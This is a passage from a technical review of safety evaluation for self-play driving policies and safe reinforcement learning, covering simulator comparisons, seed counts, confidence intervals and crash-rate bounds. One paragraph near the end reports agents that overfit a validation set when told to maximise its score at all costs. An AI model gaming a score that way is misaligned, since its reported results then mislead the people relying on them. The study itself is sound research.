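|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, testing routes | Hand-written expert | 93 v 90 | 0.07 v 0.06 |
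| CARLA, LAV routes | Hand-written expert | 99 v 92 | 0.00 v 0.04 |
| CARLA, Longest6 | Hand-written expert | 92 v 83 | 0.08 v 0.20 |
| nuPlan, reactive | PDM-Hybrid, a variant of PDM-Closed | 93.8 v 92.1 | 1.6 v 1.9 points lost |
| Waymax, rule-driven traffic | Imitation | 99.2 v 94.3 | 0.43% v 4.59% |

Gigaflow had the higher total score in every test, but its safety advantage varied a lot. It had far fewer vehicle collisions than the hand-written rules on Longest6 and about as many on CARLA's testing routes. In nuPlan the difference was 0.3 points, and Gigaflow's lead came mostly from progress. The tenfold reduction in Waymax is relative to a learned planner, because that comparison includes no rule-based one.

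The Waymax totals are also less standard than the others because Waymax has no official total. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues calculated their own from the distance driven and the share of drives without a collision or off-road incident. They gave their policy the end point of the human drive as one of its goals because the planned routes were not public. Jaeger and colleagues object that this end point can reveal which lane the human used. Knowing the lane would help more with staying on the road than with avoiding other cars.

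Sisask et al. tried to build a similar system, and their results show that a good collision record in one simulator may not hold in another. In CARLA, the better of their two policies had vehicle collision rates of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10 on the three sets of routes in the table, broadly similar to Gigaflow's. In Waymax, it crashed in 2.20 per cent of drives, five times as often as Gigaflow. The CARLA figures are based on only 15 vehicle collisions, which may be too few to reveal a real difference between the two systems. The policy was also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on a different map.

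The same policy's total scores in CARLA were 29, 17 and 23, compared with Gigaflow's 93, 99 and 92. Most of that gap came from unfinished routes and violations of CARLA's rules at red lights and stop signs, rather than from crashes. Sisask et al. gave the policy no reward for stopping at stop signs because they wanted it to treat the signs as yield signs. They watched 117 of its stop-sign violations and judged 14 per cent to be dangerous.

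Other safety gains have not been checked in a second test. CommonRoad-RL's comparisons use one set of motorway recordings, and in Jaeger and colleagues' study, PDM-Lite ran only in CARLA and PDM-Closed only in nuPlan. *TerraZero* (2026), another self-play project, quotes published scores from an outside test suite for comparison but does not run the suite itself.

### From the simulator to the road

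The papers that introduced CaRL and Gigaflow include no evidence from real roads, and both state this as a limitation. Both policies also receive the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, while a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned through self-play transfers to real-world observations after a light adaptation of the car's perception. This is evidence that the policy can cope with real sensor data, but it doesn't show how often the policy would crash among human drivers.

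*SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can diverge from human driving and fail to coordinate safely with people. Sisask et al. staged 63 encounters between two copies of their policy, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but in 59 per cent of them the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one encounter. The two copies had learned to avoid each other without following the rule that a human driver on the main road would rely on.

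## Seeds, rare crashes and the design of a rigorous comparison

None of the 63 encounters that Sisask et al. staged between copies of their driving policy ended in a collision. But another 63 encounters might include a crash, and training with a different seed might produce a worse policy. More test encounters would reduce the uncertainty about this policy, but measuring how much the method's results vary requires more training runs.

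To decide whether one finished policy is safe enough to install, a company needs to run test episodes with that policy. A claim that method A is safer than method B also covers policies that nobody has trained yet, so supporting it requires many training runs of each method and enough test episodes to judge each resulting policy.

### How many training runs are enough

Identical settings can produce very different agents. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated robot tasks, changing only the seed. On a task where the robot swings a pendulum upright, about 30 per cent of PPO's runs failed. A group that did only three runs would have a 34 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of seeing no failures. With ten runs, the chance falls to 3 per cent.

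Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval. If they repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the method's true average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard formula:

average ± t × s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their results. The multiplier t accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from a few runs. It is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.1 for twenty.

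Tomilin and colleagues measured how wide such intervals are in CRAX. They trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs. They expressed each interval's half-width, the distance from the average to either end, as a percentage of the average. Across methods, tasks, and both reward and cost, the half-width fell from about 90 per cent at two seeds to 40 per cent at three and 22 per cent at five. The gains beyond five seeds were small.

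If they used the formula above, much of the early drop would occur even if s stayed the same, because t ÷ √n falls from 9.0 for two runs to 2.5 for three and 1.2 for five.

Five seeds are still usually too few to judge whether a method meets a cost limit. If the interval's half-width is 22 per cent of the average, a method's average cost has to be below 20.5 for the whole interval to lie under a limit of 25. Constrained methods target the limit, so many of them finish with an average cost much closer to 25.

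The half-widths in this average also varied widely between tasks. With ten seeds, they were about 5 per cent on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30 per cent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, they stayed at about 30 per cent even with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

Small samples can also make results look more certain than large ones do. On Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A reader who saw only the three-seed interval could not have detected this. Researchers should therefore choose the number of seeds in advance instead of stopping when the results look stable.

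*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to using reinforcement learning on models that have already had other training, shows how to choose it. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the usual formula is:

runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The guide's own results have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99.

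The same formula gives very different numbers of runs for different CRAX tasks. On Point Goal, a half-width of 5 per cent at ten seeds implies a standard deviation of about 7 per cent of the average, so eight runs per method could detect a 10 per cent difference. Detecting the same difference on a task with a half-width of 30 per cent would take about 280 runs per method.

### Interval estimates and the interquartile mean

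In 2021, most papers on Atari games reported a single average or median from three to five runs, without an uncertainty interval. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how much this mattered by training five methods 100 times each on 26 games and scoring every run on 100 test episodes. They then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs, treating each sample as the results of a separate paper. Scores varied so much between samples that one published ranking of two methods was probably the wrong way round.

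For papers with few runs, they recommend a stratified bootstrap interval and the interquartile mean. The bootstrap draws a new set of runs for each task from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the overall score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the scores forms the interval. The interquartile mean drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement, and one extreme score hardly affects it.

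Reporting interquartile means with bootstrap intervals is now common practice. *CIG* (2026), which proposes an exploration method, does this with five seeds and calls it the "community accepted way". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) first compared methods on three seeds, then added six more to check that the differences weren't noise. Its interquartile mean over the nine seeds leaves out the two best and the two worst.

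Leaving out the worst runs is a serious drawback when assessing safety. Suppose seven of nine training runs end with a cost of 20 and two end with a cost of 200. The interquartile mean is 20 and the ordinary mean is 60. If the limit is 25, a method that produces a dangerous robot in two of nine runs would pass on the interquartile mean.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prefer the ordinary mean for a similar reason, since it keeps the bad results that matter to anyone who needs a reliable method. Tanaka and Mahmood add that an interval for the average doesn't describe the spread of the runs, because it shrinks towards zero as researchers add runs while the share of failed runs stays the same. They recommend plotting every run and reporting the 5th to 95th percentile range. A safety paper can do both and also state how many runs exceeded the cost limit.

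### What a clean test record proves

A crash rate has its own problem, because a safe policy may not crash at all during the test. Suppose a car crashes in a share p of episodes. The chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, if the episodes are independent. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record becomes a 5 per cent coincidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

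p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hundred episodes without a crash are therefore consistent with a crash rate of up to about 3 per cent. LA-RL had a perfect score in 100 tests at low density, but it could still fail in one drive out of 34. Ruling out a crash rate of 1 per cent takes 300 crash-free episodes, and ruling out 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. The rule also works for distance. Showing that a car crashes less often than the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km would take about 2.5 million km without a crash.

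Some papers use a slightly stricter convention that leaves 2.5 per cent at each end of the interval, which changes the rule to 3.7 ÷ n. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives an upper limit of 7.1 per cent for an outcome that occurred in none of 50 training seeds, where 3 ÷ n would give 6 per cent. The bound applies to training runs as well as episodes, so a method that succeeds in 20 training runs in a row could still fail in up to 14 per cent of future runs.

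If a policy always acts the same way and the simulator replays the same scene 100 times, the 100 runs count as only one independent episode.

Comparing two low crash rates takes many more episodes than bounding one. With the same error rates as before, the number per method is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For crash rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,670 episodes for each method. The method with the higher rate would crash about 47 times and the other about 23 times. Distinguishing 10 per cent from 5 per cent takes only about 430 episodes for each method, while distinguishing 0.1 from 0.05 per cent takes about 47,000.

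Many driving papers use 100 episodes. If one car crashes in 1 per cent of episodes and another in 0.5 per cent, there is about a 53 per cent chance that the first car will have no more crashes than the safer one in a test of that size.

Running both cars through the same scenes can reduce the number of scenes needed. If the safer car crashes only in scenes where the other one also crashes, about 1,560 shared scenes are enough. The actual reduction will be smaller, because two policies rarely fail in exactly the same scenes.

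### Why test episodes can't replace training seeds

Test episodes take little compute, so researchers can train one policy per method and test it a million times. This measures that policy's crash rate very precisely, but it doesn't measure how much the crash rate would vary between training runs.

Suppose a method's policies have an average crash rate of p, and the rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of τ. With k runs and m test episodes for each, the squared standard error of the measured crash rate is

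τ² ÷ k + [p(1 − p) − τ²] ÷ (k × m)

More test episodes shrink only the second term. The table assumes an average crash rate of 1 per cent and a τ of 0.5 percentage points.

| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.13 |

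Testing 20 policies over a total of 20,000 episodes gives an estimate of a method's crash rate almost four times as precise as testing one policy over a million episodes. If each method's crash rate varies between training runs by half its average, distinguishing a 1 per cent crash rate from a 0.5 per cent rate takes about 15 training runs per method, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

### A worked design

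Suppose a group wants to test whether a new constrained method (A) is safer than PPO-Lagrangian (B) for simulated robots. The design below uses CRAX because it is fast enough to run many seeds.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Tuning tasks | Point Circle and Spider Lift, level 1 |
| Test tasks | Point Goal, Point Push, Humanoid Velocity and Humanoid Height, level 2 |
| Cost limits | 10, 25 and 40 |
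| Tuning budget | 20 settings for each method, three seeds per task |
| Final runs | 20 new seeds for each method, task and limit |
| Test of each policy | 1,000 episodes |
| References | PPO without a constraint, a motionless robot and a simple steering rule |
| Second simulator | Safety-Gymnasium |

The test tasks include two navigation and two locomotion tasks, because the ranking of methods has differed between the two types. Unconstrained PPO's published costs on these four tasks range from 52.1 to 1,244.7, so all three cost limits are binding. Using several limits shows whether the best method changes along the return-cost frontier.

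The tuning tasks are different from the test tasks. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recommends this separation and notes that it has become less common. Each method gets the same number of trials, and the group picks the setting with the highest return among those that meet a limit of 25. Both A and B may need other settings at limits of 10 or 40, but they share the same kind of disadvantage. The final runs use new seeds because the best of 20 settings on three seeds tends to look better than it is.

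The group also has to record exact software versions. In Castro's Atari example, two popular libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life, and two others don't.

#### Reference policies

The design includes a motionless robot as well as unconstrained PPO, so that readers can tell whether an agent may have kept its cost low by barely moving. In Humanoid Height, the reward for each step is the forward speed plus 1, minus a small penalty for effort. A humanoid that stayed still for a full 1,000-step episode would therefore earn about 1,000. On level 2, the PID version of PPO earned 1,087 and FOCOPS 1,244, so these agents may hardly have moved.

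For the navigation tasks, the group can write a rule that needs no training, steers the Point robot towards its target and turns it away from any hazard within a set distance. If neither A nor B beats the rule, the difference between them has little practical importance. In a driving study, an untrained rule that keeps the car in its lane at the lowest speed would serve the same purpose.

#### What counts as a win

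The group should write down its criterion before the final runs. It could reasonably count A as safer than B if A's policies exceed the limit by less on average and A's return is at least 95 per cent of B's. A run whose finished policy stays within the limit has an excess of zero, as in Safety Gym's protocol.

The score has to come from the final policy. Agarwal and colleagues found that some Atari papers had reported the best score reached at any point in training. When they scored an older method called DER the same way, it did far better than CURL, whose paper had reported that CURL beat DER. Reporting the training step with the lowest cost would overstate a method's safety just as much.

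Four tasks and three limits make 12 comparisons. If A and B were equally safe and each comparison had a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46 per cent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. With 20 seeds per method, the correction raises the smallest difference a single comparison can detect from 0.9 to about 1.2 standard deviations between runs.

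For each run, the group should report harm during training separately, giving the total number of unsafe steps and the cumulative violation (the average excess over the limit during training). If training took place on real robots, the tuning runs would also cause harm, so the report should include their totals.

Finally, the group would publish its code, every setting it tried and the result of every run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware and the tuning procedure as the minimum to report. Raw results also let readers apply a different cost limit or scoring rule without retraining.

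### The number of runs and the computing time

| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning in CRAX | 3 methods × 20 settings × 2 tasks × 3 seeds | 360 |
| A and B in CRAX | 2 methods × 4 tasks × 3 limits × 20 seeds | 480 |
| PPO in CRAX | 4 tasks × 20 seeds | 80 |
| Tuning in Safety-Gymnasium | 3 methods × 10 settings × 2 tasks × 3 seeds | 180 |
| Final runs in Safety-Gymnasium | 3 methods × 2 tasks × 10 seeds | 60 |
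| Total | | 1,160 |

The 920 CRAX runs take 500 million steps each. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, PPO trained on Reach at 621,000 steps per second, so a run takes 13 minutes. CRAX simulates the humanoid at up to 340,000 steps per second. If the humanoid runs reach that speed and the others run as fast as Reach, all 920 will take about 11 days on one H100.

Testing adds almost nothing to the total number of simulation steps. Running a thousand episodes with each of the 560 final policies takes at most 840 million steps, fewer than two training runs require.

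The Safety-Gymnasium part checks the direction of the result, using one limit of 25 and ten seeds. Point Circle and Ant Velocity are used for tuning, and Point Goal and Humanoid Velocity for testing. At 10 million steps per run, this part needs 2.4 billion steps. Tomilin and colleagues measured top speeds of 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second in Safety-Gymnasium, depending on the task, so it takes between one and a half and nine days.

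### Is rigorous benchmarking too expensive?

Jordan and colleagues argued in 2024 that comparisons like this are usually infeasible. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 small classic environments, so they knew almost exactly how well each algorithm performed. They then sampled from these results to simulate experiments with 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked the conclusions against the performance they had measured from the full set of runs.

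When every environment had equal weight, the 95 per cent intervals became reliable only above about 100 seeds for each algorithm in each environment. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. Comparing fewer algorithms made this easier unless the top ones performed similarly, and using more environments also helped.

Agarwal and colleagues' earlier finding that bootstrap intervals work well with as few as ten runs came from an easier test. They checked the interval for one algorithm's overall score on 26 games, whereas Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, which is closer to what a ranking needs. A study of only two methods is somewhere between these tests in difficulty.

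Jordan and colleagues made an exception for groups with thousands of processor cores and algorithms that run in a few minutes. CRAX comes close to those conditions with a single graphics processor. Its main evaluation took two weeks on one H100, compared with an estimated time of close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

Both figures look slightly low, though the difference between weeks and years holds. Eight methods, 24 tests and ten seeds make 1,920 runs, or 960 billion steps. That takes 18 days at the speed measured on Reach, and about a year and a half at Safety-Gymnasium's top speed. The estimate also leaves out the tuning sweeps and the seed study.

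The next table applies the same speeds to the CRAX part of the worked design, with different numbers of seeds in the final runs.

| Final seeds | Training runs | CRAX, one H100 | Safety-Gymnasium at 20,000 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 920 | 11 days | 9 months |
| 100 | 3,160 | 40 days | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 28,360 | 1 year | 22 years |

A hundred seeds are therefore feasible for a two-method comparison in CRAX, and a group with several graphics processors could finish in a week or two. The objection still holds for Safety-Gymnasium. It also holds for any simulator in which a training run takes a day, since even the 20-seed version would then take one machine two and a half years.

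Jordan and colleagues also object that a benchmark shows which algorithm did well but not why. They recommend controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. Of 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, 91 per cent included a benchmark and 35 per cent included such an experiment.

One of their examples compares two ways of making an agent explore a small grid of four rooms. One gives the agent a bonus for trying rarely used actions, and the other starts some episodes in rarely visited places. They measured how good the agent's decisions became across the whole grid, including places it seldom reached. Starting from rarely visited places improved decisions over a larger area, which a ranking by final return would not have shown. The grid is so small that 100 runs take little computation.

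Safe reinforcement learning has many questions like this. Restoring CPO's failure predictor on Safety Gym, for example, would need only one algorithm and a few tasks. The clip sweep on Point Push is another example. Extra seeds reduce noise but can't correct an unfair comparison, so running a thousand at the default clip would have measured FOCOPS's lead very precisely without showing that it depended on the clip.

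Fast simulation helps with both benchmarks and scientific tests. A claim that A is safer than B still needs a benchmark, because understanding why a multiplier stops oscillating doesn't establish how often the resulting robot enters a hazard. When a small budget would otherwise go to a ranking from three seeds, scientific tests are a better use of it.

### Overfitting to a fixed benchmark

A comparison needs fixed tasks, but a field that uses the same tasks for years may develop methods that suit little else. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for controlling buildings, repeats a 2021 warning that this may produce overfitting instead of real progress. Castro has the same concern about Atari games. He compared DQN with a successor, Rainbow, on different subsets of the games and found that the ranking could change greatly with the subset.

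Evidence from other parts of machine learning is more reassuring. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that when researchers built new test sets for old benchmarks, most improvements carried over. In the paper's own experiments, AI agents developed models for eight datasets while checking their scores on a validation set. A second agent could usually match the result without seeing the validation set, using only a summary of 32 tokens (words or word fragments). The successful strategies were therefore too simple to contain much that was specific to the validation set.

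However, when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents did overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on data held back from the agents. Their datasets also didn't include reinforcement learning environments, where researchers often tune and test on the same tasks. When researchers adjust a safe-RL method until it wins on Point Goal at a limit of 25, their process is more like the experiment in which the agents overfit than the first one.

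New tasks are the most direct check. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) generate families of test systems whose best policies are known in advance. Researchers can then draw new systems and measure how far each method falls short of the best possible result. A version with cost limits would show how much of a safe method's lost return is due to the limit and how much to poor learning.

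As a simpler check, the worked design can include training at unpublished difficulty levels. Each CRAX task has a setting that controls its difficulty. In Point Push, for example, it is the speed of the moving target, which is 0.3 on level 2 and 0.6 on level 3. After the group has frozen its code and settings, someone outside the group could choose the new values, such as a target speed of 0.45. Training A, B and PPO on these versions of the four test tasks, with 20 seeds and a limit of 25, would take another 240 runs, or about three days. If A's lead is much smaller there than on the published levels, its settings or design probably fit the benchmark too closely.
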